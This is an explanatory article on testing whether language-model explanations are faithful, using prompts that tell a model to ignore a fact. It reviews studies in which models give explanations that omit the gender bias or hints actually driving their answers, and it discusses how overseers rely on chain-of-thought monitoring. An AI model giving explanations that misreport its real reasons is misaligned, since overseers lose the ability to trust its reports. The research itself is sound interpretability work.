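# Telling a language model to ignore what it knows as a test of its explanations

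## Why tell a model to ignore what it knows?

An override instruction is a sentence in a prompt that tells a language model to ignore or replace something it learned in training, such as "Do not use the botanical definition of fruit." Models often justify an answer with a fact that isn't in the question. To test this explanation, an experimenter can tell the model not to use that fact, ask again, and compare the new answer and justification with the old ones.

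A language model produces text using its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Training also stores a great deal of knowledge in the weights, such as the capital of France, the side effects of aspirin, and the meaning of the word "fruit". This is the model's background knowledge, or parametric knowledge in the technical literature. The context is everything in the prompt, including the question and any documents or instructions. Augenstein (2026) reports in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that models often ignore context that conflicts with what they learned in training, and that the weights can also hold facts that conflict with one another.

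A model can explain itself before or after it answers. Many current models first write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought. According to Sun's *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers introduced the technique mainly because it raised scores on problems that take several steps. It also gave readers something to inspect, and Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls it a boon for safety researchers. A model can also give reasons after it answers, when someone asks why. In *Faithfulness Serum*, Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026) prefer to study these later reasons because, they argue, a model writes them specifically to justify a decision, whereas a chain of thought is often just working on the way to one. There is also a case for studying the chain of thought, since only text that comes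 before an answer can have influenced it.

Explanations of either kind can mix information from the prompt with the model's background knowledge. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, measured this in three open models with seven to nine billion parameters by tracking how far the internal activity at each step of an explanation leaned towards the prompt or background knowledge. The models drew on both, but slightly more on background knowledge.

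### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer, and plausible if it convinces a reader. It can easily be plausible without being faithful, because a model trained on human writing has seen many sensible-sounding justifications and can produce one for nearly any answer. Jacovi and Goldberg drew this distinction in 2020, and later work relies heavily on it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper about a tool that puts a model's internal activity into words, also adopts their view that faithfulness comes in degrees, so an explanation can get partial credit.

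Plausibility is easier to measure than faithfulness, since readers can rate it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, so nobody can check an explanation against them directly.

### Editing the question

The usual way to test an explanation is to treat it as a prediction. If a model says it chose a job candidate for her experience, then changing her experience should be able to change the answer, and changing something the explanation never mentioned should not. The experimenter makes one of these changes, asks again, and checks whether the answer fits the prediction.

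In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse: an intelligent, compassionate 54-year-old man, or a 26-year-old woman who enjoys helping people and solves problems well. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited skills, character and age, but never gender. The researchers then swapped only the candidates' genders. If the explanations had been faithful, the model should still have chosen the 26-year-old, now a man. Instead, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still did not mention gender.

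To turn this into a score, Matton and colleagues have a second model list the concepts in a question (the candidates' ages, say, or their genders) and rewrite the question with one concept changed at a time. They then compute two numbers for each concept. The first is its causal effect, which measures how much the answers shift when the concept changes:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}'|} \sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

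Here $x$ is the question, $c$ is the concept's present value, $c'$ ranges over the alternative values in $\mathcal{C}'$, and $P(Y \mid x)$ is the distribution of the model's answers over many tries. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when an edit leaves that distribution unchanged and grows as the two distributions differ more. The second number is the probability that the model's explanations, for the original question and its edited versions, imply that the concept mattered. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the two numbers across all its concepts. A score near 1 means that the explanations tend to cite the concepts with the largest effects on the answer.

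On 30 questions designed to bring out social stereotypes, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The uncertainty is large (the 90% interval runs from 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o), so the ranking deserves little weight. The individual cases are more informative. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping at a bake sale. One asks for help with the measurements, the other double-checks the oven, and the question is which of them is generally incompetent. All three models nearly always chose "undetermined". GPT-4o's explanations always cited the men's tasks, which had almost no effect on its answer, and never their wealth, which had a large effect. When the words about wealth were removed, GPT-4o often picked the man who had asked for help. The ambiguity it cited for declining to choose was therefore at best part of the reason.

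Alon and colleagues instead add a hint, such as a line reporting that a Stanford professor favours answer C, and keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. A faithful explanation of the switch has to mention the hint, and most of the explanations did not. Newer models have this problem too. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues score explanations by how well they help an observer predict a model's other answers. They gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car will kill four men if it drives straight on and four women if it swerves. The model chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when they swapped the genders.

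An edit can also support an explanation. Karvonen and colleagues investigated why Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 tries. The proposed explanation was that the parameter names, "max" and "min", had misled the model. When they renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the error in one of 30 tries.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that all tests of this kind compare outputs with outputs and never look inside the model. In their view, the tests measure self-consistency, which a faithful explainer must have but an unfaithful one may also have. A failed test is therefore stronger evidence of unfaithfulness than a passed test is of faithfulness. The nurse explanations failed, and it is hard to see how an explanation that leaves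 out gender could fully account for those choices.

### A reason that is not in the question

In the bake-sale case, Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training taught the models to avoid potentially harmful questions about social groups. If so, the habit is stored in the weights, and the edit exposed it only because a few words about money in the text trigger it, and an experimenter can delete those words.

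Some explanations rely on knowledge that isn't stated in the question. A model asked whether a tomato is a fruit might answer yes, "because it develops from the flower and holds seeds". The question doesn't contain that definition, but the experimenter can still swap the tomato for something else. The answer should change to no for a carrot, and also for rhubarb, which people eat as dessert but which is a stalk. Answers that stay botanically correct through such swaps are consistent with the explanation. They are equally consistent with a model that has memorised which foods count as fruits (the tomato's status is common trivia) and adds the definition afterwards because it sounds right. Telling the two apart would require removing the definition while leaving everything else in place, and no edit to the question does that.

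Printing the definition in the question and then deleting it would not help either. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) point out that when an experiment corrupts a model's written reasoning, erasing a statement from the context does not erase the knowledge from the weights, and the model may reconstruct what is missing. They therefore distinguish contextual faithfulness, which is how the answer depends on the text in the context, from parametric faithfulness, which is whether the stated reasoning matches what the weights contribute.

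Input-editing studies have mostly avoided such cases, for good reasons. Matton and colleagues restrict their method to questions that include their own context. Their medical questions come from a licensing exam, and they used only those that describe a patient, leaving out those that ask directly for a piece of knowledge, such as which of several options is a symptom of schizophrenia. Mayne and colleagues keep each edited question close to the original, partly because a distant one tests what the model happens to know. They borrow an example in which a model says a hummingbird outweighs a pea and explains this by comparing their weights. Whether the same model will judge a pea as heavy as a dollar bill depends on what it believes a dollar bill weighs, which isn't in the explanation.

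One behaviour in Karvonen and colleagues' collection is closer to the tomato example. A model converting a user's code to MATLAB, a programming language, discarded the user's data and plotted a sine wave instead. The explanation was that the model had a strong default of plotting sine waves in MATLAB, which also appeared in other MATLAB prompts but never in R or JavaScript. Comparing prompts could show when the default appears, but it could not remove the default from the model while keeping MATLAB in the request.

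### Suppression and replacement

With an override instruction, the experimenter leaves the question unchanged and adds a sentence about the knowledge behind the answer, in an attempt to do what the edits cannot. Islam and colleagues already use a broad version in their experiments, with one instruction to follow only the context and another to follow only background knowledge. The override instructions discussed here more narrowly target a single fact or definition, and they come in two forms.

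Suppression forbids the use of a fact and puts nothing in its place:

> Is a tomato a fruit? Do not use the botanical definition of fruit. Answer yes or no, and give your reason.

Replacement supplies something else to use instead:

> Is a tomato a fruit? Here, "fruit" means a sweet plant food eaten as dessert. Answer yes or no, and give your reason.

Suppression and replacement mirror the two edits that Matton and colleagues make to questions, which are removing a concept and changing its value. With replacement, the experimenter knows the right response in advance. A tomato is not a fruit under the dessert definition, so a model that applies the definition should answer no, and its reason should mention sweetness or dessert and leave seeds out. With suppression, the right response is much less definite. A model told to ignore botany could reasonably comply by going by kitchen usage and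 answering no, by falling back on the remembered verdict and answering yes, or by objecting that the question now has no definite answer.

Another problem with suppression is that the prompt has to name what it forbids, so it mentions the botanical definition, which the original question did not. Replacement can avoid naming the old definition, but it adds new material, and the answer may change more because of the new definition than because the old one is absent.

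Both forms are practical because they require only the ability to send prompts and read replies. Anyone who uses a commercial model through its public interface can do that, but can't change the model's weights. The weakness of both forms is that a forbidden definition remains in the weights, whereas deleting words from a question removes them from it. Only experiments can show how far models comply with the instruction.

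### What overseers rely on

People increasingly supervise AI systems by reading explanations. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which one AI agent reviews another's actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls the ability to monitor models in this broad sense a core pillar of the company's safety cases (its arguments that a system is safe) and acknowledges that the company has so far relied partly on chains of thought. Mayne and colleagues warn that such oversight gives only an illusion of transparency if the text systematically misreports the reasons.

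Much of what an overseer reads will rely on background knowledge. Suppose a coding agent deletes a folder and explains in its reasoning that folders named "cache" are always safe to delete. The task never stated that rule, and an overseer can find it sensible without knowing whether it is why the agent deleted the folder. The overseer could rerun the case on a copy of the system and add the sentence "In this project, the cache folder holds the only copy of the data." If the agent deletes the folder again and gives a new justification, the overseer has reason to doubt the first one.

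## What would the result of such a test prove?

If a model answers "Yes, because it develops from the flower and holds seeds", its explanation implies that the botanical definition of fruit helped to produce the "yes". If that is true, and an instruction to ignore the definition really stops it from influencing the model, the answer should change unless something else also supports it. The experimenter therefore records whether the answer changed and whether the new explanation still relies on the definition.

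If the instruction changes the model's answer, that change is evidence about the original explanation. The new explanation is mainly evidence about whether the model followed the instruction, and it may also be unfaithful. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) defines a faithfulness metric as a function of a question, an answer, an explanation and a model. The instruction alters the question, so a score for the new explanation does not apply to the original one.

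Deciding whether the answer changed takes more than two runs. Models often choose their words partly at random, and Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, warn against treating a single run as definitive. If a model says "yes" to the tomato question 80% of the time, two runs of the very same prompt will disagree 32% of the time. It also isn't enough to check whether the most common answer flipped. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, point out that this would count a move from 49% to 51% and ignore one from 1% to 49%. They measure the whole shift with the total variation distance:

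$$\mathrm{TVD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{x} |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

Here $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ are the probabilities of answer $x$ before and after the intervention. If the instruction lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 60%, the distance is 0.35, even though most replies are still "yes". For simplicity, the answer in the outcomes below either changes or stays the same.

### The four outcomes

| | New explanation drops f | New explanation keeps f |
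|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | "No. People cook it and serve it as a vegetable." | "No. It has seeds, but that does not make it a fruit." |
| Answer stays | "Yes. It is juicy and grows on a vine." | "Yes. It develops from the flower and holds seeds." |

The reply "No. People cook it and serve it as a vegetable" best supports the original explanation, since the model stopped answering "yes" when told to ignore botany. But the model may have said "no" only because the prompt seemed to call for it. The botanical and culinary meanings of "fruit" are so often contrasted that ruling out the botanical one hints at the culinary one. A model that originally recited a piece of trivia could pick up on this hint as easily as one that had applied the definition.

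When the answer changes but the explanation still mentions seeds, the interpretation depends on how the explanation uses them. In "It has seeds, but that does not make it a fruit", the model mentions the botanical criterion in order to set it aside, so it is following the instruction. It would be stranger for the model to give the seeds as its reason for "no", because the botanical definition supports "yes". In that case, the instruction most likely changed the answer in some other way and the model attached a stock justification. Automatic scoring can miss this difference. Siegel and colleagues searched explanations for the word they had inserted, and they acknowledge that this ignores how the explanation uses the word.

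The reply "Yes. It is juicy and grows on a vine" is the hardest to interpret. The definition may never have affected the answer, in which case the original explanation did not describe how the model reached it. The definition may have mattered, but another reason was also enough for a "yes". Or the definition may still be producing the "yes" even though the model no longer mentions it, which would be leakage despite the appearance of compliance.

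A single explanation that doesn't mention f is weak evidence that f played no part in the answer, and weaker still when the prompt has just told the model to avoid f. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation which leaves out an influence may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text can't list everything that went into an answer. In hint tests like those of Alon and colleagues, when a hint changed the answer, three small open models failed to mention it in at least 80% of their chains of thought. But when the hint was a professor's opinion and the researchers sampled 16 chains of thought per question from Gemma-3-4B, the chance that at least one mentioned the hint was close to 90%. For the other two models it stayed below 50%, and for hints hidden in the formatting, extra samples made little difference.

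If the model repeats "Yes. It develops from the flower and holds seeds", the instruction has failed, as anyone reading the reply can see. The model still used f, so the trial doesn't show whether it would give the same answer without f. A careless scorer might record that the model gave the same answer without f and count this against the original explanation.

### What has to hold

Getting from "the answer changed" to "the answer depended on f" takes several assumptions, and each needs its own control.

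The most obvious assumption is that the instruction removes f's influence. A good check is a question on which botany and ordinary usage clearly disagree. Botanists call the winged seed case of a maple a fruit, but almost nobody else does, so a model that still calls it a fruit under the instruction is probably still using botany. Tutek and colleagues change a model's weights to make it unlearn one step of its reasoning. As a comparable check, they measure how much less probable the step has become. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, the average reduction was 21% on questions about sport and 48% on questions that need several steps of reasoning. They don't aim for 100%, because this would probably damage the model's fluency. So removal can be partial even when the experimenter can change the weights.

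The instruction must also have no other effect on the model. Language models can react to changes that people would consider trivial. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) gave the language model Qwen2.5-72B a description of an older man sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building, and asked whether it follows that the man is outdoors. The model gave "it follows" a probability of 0.2%. When they changed "the building" to "the greyish building", this rose to 93.8%, and the model's explanation didn't mention the colour. Such jumps are rare (on another of their datasets, 1.4% of inserted words changed this model's answer), but an instruction about the topic of the question is a bigger change than one added adjective.

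One control is a dummy instruction with the same form and a different target, such as "Do not use the geological definition of rock." If that also changes the answer about the tomato from "yes" to "no", the change wasn't due to botany. Another control is to run the real instruction on questions that don't involve f. Tutek and colleagues run a similar check on unlearning, using 20 other questions from the same dataset. In Llama-3-8B, between 96% and 98% of those answers stayed the same after unlearning.

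The test also assumes that the model still solves the same problem rather than acting a part. A model told to set botany aside might imitate someone who has never heard of botany, or give the opposite of its usual answer because the instruction suggests that the usual answer is unwelcome. Asking about apples can help detect this, because an apple is a fruit in both cooking and botany, and the model should therefore still answer "yes". If it denies that apples are fruits or claims not to know, it is doing something other than answering without f.

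A model may also react to the words in an instruction without following what it asks. Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, gave older models the premise "If cats were vegetarians" and checked whether they then preferred to feed cats cabbages or fish. RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, preferred the cabbage-type ending in 61% of a large set of such items. The researchers then added "In reality" before the sentence about feeding cats, which makes fish the right answer again. RoBERTa still preferred the cabbage-type ending in 57%, so it had mostly reacted to the word "vegetarians". GPT-3 fell from 71% to 28%, so it was following the premise much more, and current models are far more capable than either. The same control is easy to build for an override instruction, using a sentence that mentions f without forbidding it, such as "Botanists have their own definition of fruit."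 If the model also answers "no" after this sentence, it is reacting to the mention of f.

### Two sufficient reasons

Even if the instruction works perfectly, the model's answer may not change. A model may store both the definition of a fruit and the separate fact that a tomato is one, and either is enough for a "yes". Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined. *Representation in large language models* (2025) illustrates the search for causes with a house that either a grease fire or a lightning strike burned down. An investigator with a time machine could go back, prevent one of them and see what happens. An experimenter can do something close to this with a language model by running it again. But if both happened and each was enough to burn down the house, it would still burn without the lightning, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that the lightning was not a cause.

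This complication probably arises fairly often. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes redundancy as very common in neural networks, where many units work in parallel and some have similar effects. Some causes show up only after the experimenter switches off another, so testing components one at a time can miss part of the mechanism.

The remedy is to forbid reasons in combination. For the tomato, one run forbids using the definition, one forbids relying on remembered statements about tomatoes, and one forbids both. If the model still answers "yes" under each prohibition alone but not under both, either reason was enough. The number of runs grows quickly, since five candidate reasons have 31 combinations, and the experimenter can forbid only the reasons that come to mind. "Do not rely on what you have read about tomatoes" is also a much vaguer instruction than "Do not use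 the botanical definition", and more likely to have other effects. Switching to plants with no well-known answer can be easier, but it tests the model's general habit rather than its original answer about the tomato.

If two reasons did support the "yes", the original explanation was true but incomplete in Zaman and Srivastava's sense, because it left out the trivia. A score that marks it as unfaithful because the answer didn't change would be wrong.

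### How far a result should move an estimate

A made-up example shows how much these problems matter. Let D be the hypothesis that f helped to produce the answer, alone or alongside another reason, and suppose that D has a probability of 0.5 before the test. If D is true, the answer changes under the instruction with probability 0.65. If D is false, it changes with probability 0.10, because of side effects and chance. Bayes' rule then gives:

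$$P(D \mid \text{change}) = \frac{0.65 \times 0.5}{0.65 \times 0.5 + 0.10 \times 0.5} \approx 0.87$$

$$P(D \mid \text{no change}) = \frac{0.35 \times 0.5}{0.35 \times 0.5 + 0.90 \times 0.5} = 0.28$$

If the model's answer changes when it is told to ignore a fact, that is fairly strong evidence that the answer depended on the fact. An unchanged answer is only moderate evidence that it didn't, because answers that do depend on the fact still stay the same 35% of the time.

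To see where the 0.65 might come from, let $r$ be the chance, when D is true, that the instruction removes f's influence and nothing else holds the answer in place. Suppose that the answer then always changes, and that otherwise it changes at the background rate of 0.10. The probability of a change under D is $r + 0.10(1 - r)$, which equals 0.65 when $r$ is about 0.61. After no change, the background rate cancels out:

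$$P(D \mid \text{no change}) = \frac{1 - r}{2 - r}$$

| $r$ | Probability of D after a change | Probability of D after no change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An unchanged answer nearly rules out D if the instruction is strong, but barely moves the estimate from 0.5 if the instruction is weak ($r = 0.20$). A changed answer is still some evidence for D even with a weak instruction. So if 80% of answers stay the same under an override instruction, the experimenter has learned very little about the explanations until the controls show that the instruction works.

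Repeating the test with varied wording gives better evidence than running one sentence a hundred times. Two independent trials without a change would lower the estimate from 0.5 to 0.13, but two runs with the same wording are not independent. If "Do not use the botanical definition" fails to affect the model once, it will probably fail again.

The same arithmetic shows a weakness of replacement. Suppose the model switches to "no" under the dessert definition. A model that had applied the botanical definition would do that, but so would one that had been reciting trivia, because the new definition determines the answer for both. If the probability of a switch is 0.90 in either case, observing one leaves the estimate at 0.5. Replacement is a good test of whether a model can apply a definition it is given, but suppression is better for finding out whether it was using the old one, even though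 the replies are less predictable.

### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank's self-consistency objection applies to override tests too, since the experimenter still only compares replies. They argue that one part of a model could produce the answer and another the explanation, so the two could agree without a common cause. They compare this to a police interrogation, where a suspect whose story has been consistent so far may be truthful, or the officer may not yet have asked the question that would expose a contradiction. Any verdict of "faithful" is therefore provisional.

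They also ran existing tests on the same 11 models. On a task that asks how two sentences relate logically, between 1% and 65% of LLaMA-2-7B's explanations passed, depending on the test. GPT-2, a much weaker model, often scored exactly 0% or 100% because it ignored the edits. The results may vary partly because the tests measure different aspects of faithfulness. But override tests could have the same problem as the GPT-2 results, because a model that ignores every instruction would also look perfectly steady.

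Siegel and colleagues replied in their 2024 paper that an intervention reveals something about a model's real reasoning process. If changing part of the input changes the output, the process depends on that part, and one can check whether the explanation reflects this dependence. They add that looking inside a model isn't guaranteed to reveal the process either. One method that searched internal activity for what a model "knows" picked up features unrelated to knowledge.

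The reply works best for edits to the question, where the experimenter knows exactly what changed. An override instruction adds a sentence to the prompt. If the answer then changes, this shows directly that the model responds to that sentence, but concluding that the original answer depended on f requires all of the assumptions above.

Testing a model's outputs can refute its claim that an answer depended on a particular piece of knowledge. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, note that one suitable case is enough to disprove faithfulness, whereas proving it would take a vast number. Suppose a model says that it called the tomato a fruit only because of the botanical definition. If controls show that the instruction reliably stops the model from using botany, and it still answers "yes", then the definition was not the only thing supporting that answer,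 whatever was going on inside the model. But an unchanged answer is nearly worthless as evidence when the instruction is weak, so the refutation is only as convincing as the controls showing that the instruction worked.

Jacovi and Goldberg also prefer degrees of faithfulness to a simple verdict because faithfulness is easy to disprove. Any explanation simplifies, so a determined tester will always find some input where it goes wrong. Measuring a degree requires testing facts that the explanation leaves out as well as facts that it cites, because an explanation that lists everything will always include the right cause. Siegel and colleagues encountered this problem in 2024 with Llama-2-70B, whose explanations on commonsense questions tended to repeat much of the question. These explanations missed an influential inserted word 24% of the time, slightly less than the 29% on the sentence-pair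 task, but the correlation between a word's influence and its appearance in the explanation was only 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the sentence pairs.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, compared output tests with tests that change a model's weights. They trained three small open models to score better on one kind of test and checked whether the models also improved on the other. Training on output tests raised the weight-based score in 40 of 48 cases, though the average gains were small. Training on the weight-based test raised output scores in 47 of 55. The two kinds of test therefore seem to have something in common, which counts against dismissing output tests as mere checks of consistency. But training on one output test improved the score on another in only 96 of 144 cases,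 so output tests are not interchangeable. None of them used an override instruction. In a thesis from November 2026, Sun still calls it unclear whether current metrics capture faithfulness, self-consistency or something narrower.

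## Has the method been used to score explanations?

Zaman and Srivastava's *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* comes closest, but it uses override instructions to test faithfulness metrics rather than any particular model's explanations. A metric is only useful if it scores faithful explanations higher than unfaithful ones. This is hard to check because nobody knows the true reason for a model's answer. Zaman and Srivastava therefore put a reason in the prompt and assume that the model answers for that reason.

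### Two versions of one model

Suppose one copy of a model receives the new fact that Rihanna is a researcher, and another receives the new fact that she is a lawyer. Both should deny that she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "She is a researcher" would be faithful from the first copy but unfaithful from the second.

In this technique, called in-context editing, researchers put an altered fact in the prompt and treat the result as a model that believes it. The instruction is to "acknowledge the following new facts and use them to answer the question". This is a mild replacement instruction, because the model is never told to drop the old fact. For example, Rihanna could be both a researcher and a singer, so the model could accept the new fact without rejecting the old one.

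To score the metrics, Zaman and Srivastava adapt a measure called diagnosticity, which Chan, Kong and Liang proposed in 2022 for methods that highlight the important words in an input. Chan, Kong and Liang could use random highlights as their unfaithful examples. Random text would not pass as an explanation, so the new version, causal diagnosticity, takes its unfaithful explanations from the other copy of the model:

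$$D(\mathcal{F}) = \frac{1}{|Z|} \sum_{(\bar{\varepsilon}_i,\, \tilde{\varepsilon}_i) \in Z} \mathbb{1}\big(\mathcal{F}_{p_i, \bar{M}}(\bar{\varepsilon}_i) > \mathcal{F}_{p_i, \bar{M}}(\tilde{\varepsilon}_i)\big)$$

Here $\bar{M}$ is the copy under test (say, the researcher copy), $p_i$ is a question with its answer, $\bar{\varepsilon}_i$ is the explanation that fits this copy, and $\tilde{\varepsilon}_i$ is the one that fits the other copy. $\mathcal{F}$ is the metric's score, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. $D$ is the share of pairs in the set $Z$ for which the metric gives the faithful explanation the higher score. A metric that scored explanations at random, without ties, would get 0.5.

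The Rihanna question comes from a fact-checking task, one of four tasks. In the analogy task, a model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ___". One copy keeps Paris as the capital of France, and the other learns that the capital is a different French city. Both should still answer "France", but only the first copy can explain its answer by saying that Athens and Paris are both capitals. In the counting task, a model says how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is two, and it is still two for a copy that learns a countertop is a fruit and a grape is furniture.

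The last task uses questions that take several steps to answer, such as whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. The edits change Genghis Khan's number of children from sixteen to seven or eleven, both still more than Caesar's three. This task has only 200 questions, compared with 1,000 each for the analogy and counting tasks.

### How the metrics scored

Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For the main results, they built the explanations from the edits rather than having the models write them, so that each explanation clearly mentioned what distinguished the two copies. One metric, CC-SHAP, appears twice below because it works both for explanations that follow an answer and for chains of thought. Each cell gives the diagnosticity for Qwen and then for Gemma.

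| Metric | What a faithful explanation should do | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edits | Mention a random word added to the question, if that word changes the answer | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Simulatability | Help another model predict the answer | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
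| CC-SHAP, after the answer | Depend on the same input words as the answer | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | Depend on the same input words as the answer | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |
| Early answering | Lead to a different answer when cut short | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Filler tokens | Lead to a different answer when dots replace it | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
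| Adding mistakes | Lead to a different answer when it contains an error | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | Lead to the same answer when reworded | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |

No metric beat chance (0.5) by a statistically significant margin on every task and model. Paraphrasing came closest, scoring above 0.5 in all eight measurements. The difference was significant in only five, and in those it ranked the explanations correctly only 56% to 61% of the time. Filler tokens did much better on fact-checking with Qwen (0.82) but much worse than chance with Gemma (0.28). One possible reason is that a truncated explanation or a row of dots is unlike the model's usual input, so its answer may change just because the text is strange.

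On the questions with several steps, no metric was significantly better than chance, partly because of the sample size. With 200 questions, a score must reach about 0.56 or 0.57 to be significant, compared with about 0.53 for 1,000 questions. Scores showed no consistent pattern across model sizes. With the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, paraphrasing reached 0.94 on counting but only 0.40 on analogies.

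The scores near zero are far below what random guessing would get, mostly because the formula requires the faithful explanation to score strictly higher and so counts a tie as a failure. Metrics that give a yes/no verdict tie very often. In the counterfactual edits test, for example, the experimenters add a random adjective to the question. Neither "she is a researcher" nor "she is a lawyer" is likely to mention it, so both usually get the same verdict. Simulatability also produces ties. Its observer, a small Llama model, is given the prompt "If [explanation], [question]". Either explanation about Rihanna leads it to "no", because the experiment deliberately gives both copies the same answer. If a tie counted as half a success, a metric that always tied would score 0.5.

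Zaman and Srivastava also compared yes/no versions of four metrics with continuous versions, which measure how far the probability of the answer moves. The continuous versions scored higher in all 16 comparisons on Qwen, and they conclude that continuous metrics are better at telling explanations apart. Some of this improvement comes only from eliminating ties. Early answering rose from 0.014 to 0.501 on analogies, which is about what breaking the ties at random would achieve. Filler tokens rose further on fact-checking, from 0.008 to 0.824, but this improvement did not hold when the researchers changed how they obtained the explanations.

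### Did the edits work?

The scores are meaningful only if each copy answers for the reason given in its prompt. In three of the four tasks, the answer can't show whether it does. A model that ignored what its prompt said about grapes and countertops would still count two fruits, and one that ignored the new French capital would still answer "France". Fact-checking is the only task where the edit changes the right answer, from "yes" to "no".

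Zaman and Srivastava instead inferred success from perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds a text. For a text of $N$ words or word pieces $w_1, \dots, w_N$, it is:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \log P(w_j \mid w_1, \dots, w_{j-1})\Big)$$

If the model gives every word a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10, and more predictable text has a lower value. The researchers reasoned that an edited model should assign lower perplexity to its own faithful explanation than to the other copy's. This was true for nearly 100% of pairs on fact-checking, followed by questions with several steps, then counting, and finally analogies, at under 50%. The researchers suggest that analogies probably came last because the new capitals conflicted with widely known facts.

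Perplexity is a weak test of belief, though. Once a prompt states that Rihanna is a researcher, any later sentence that calls her a researcher becomes more predictable because it repeats the prompt, even if the model based its answer on something else. For the analogies, the two explanations also differ in wording, and "The capital of France is Paris" is such a common sentence that it could have low perplexity even if the model used the new capital to answer.

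If the edits failed on the analogies, the labels there are wrong, and an explanation labeled unfaithful may be the true one. A good metric would then score below 0.5. Diagnosticity alone can't show whether the CC-SHAP score of 0.32 with Qwen comes from a poor metric or from a good metric with bad labels.

Another warning sign was that the explanations Qwen wrote itself often failed to mention the edited fact on the analogy and counting tasks. The experiment depends on knowing whether the model ignored the edit or used it without reporting it. With these explanations, the fact-checking scores also fell, from 0.82 to 0.48 for the filler tokens metric and from 0.75 to 0.50 for early answering. Qwen's two best results therefore did not hold for the kind of explanation that people read.

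Two cases from Karvonen and colleagues show that a model may rely on its background knowledge even when the prompt contradicts it. In one, a user asked Qwen3-8B for an alternate-history timeline and described US president Woodrow Wilson as "the world's first fascist dictator". The model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 replies, and in 27 of the 30 its reasoning didn't discuss how to portray him. When the researchers gave him a fictional name, only 3 of 30 replies described a peace-seeker, so the model's knowledge of the real Wilson had evidently overridden the description in the prompt.

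The other case is the random-number function whose parameter names, "max" and "min", misled Gemma. Adding a comment that explained what each parameter really did reduced the share of replies with the error only from 87% to 73%. The comment in effect redefined the two words, but Gemma still mostly followed their usual meanings.

A better check on in-context editing would ask both copies a new question that they should answer differently, such as whether Rihanna works in a courtroom. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that other researchers have built tests of whether edits carry over to new questions, but considered building such tests for their own tasks too much work.

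### Changing the weights instead

For comparison, Zaman and Srivastava repeated three tasks on Qwen with MEMIT, a method that changes the model's weights. MEMIT locates the layers that seem to store a fact and adjusts them so that the model completes a phrase such as "Rihanna is a" with a different word. After the edit, the prompt doesn't need to mention the new fact. Each fact has to fit a rigid template with a subject, a relation and an object, which ruled out the questions with several steps.

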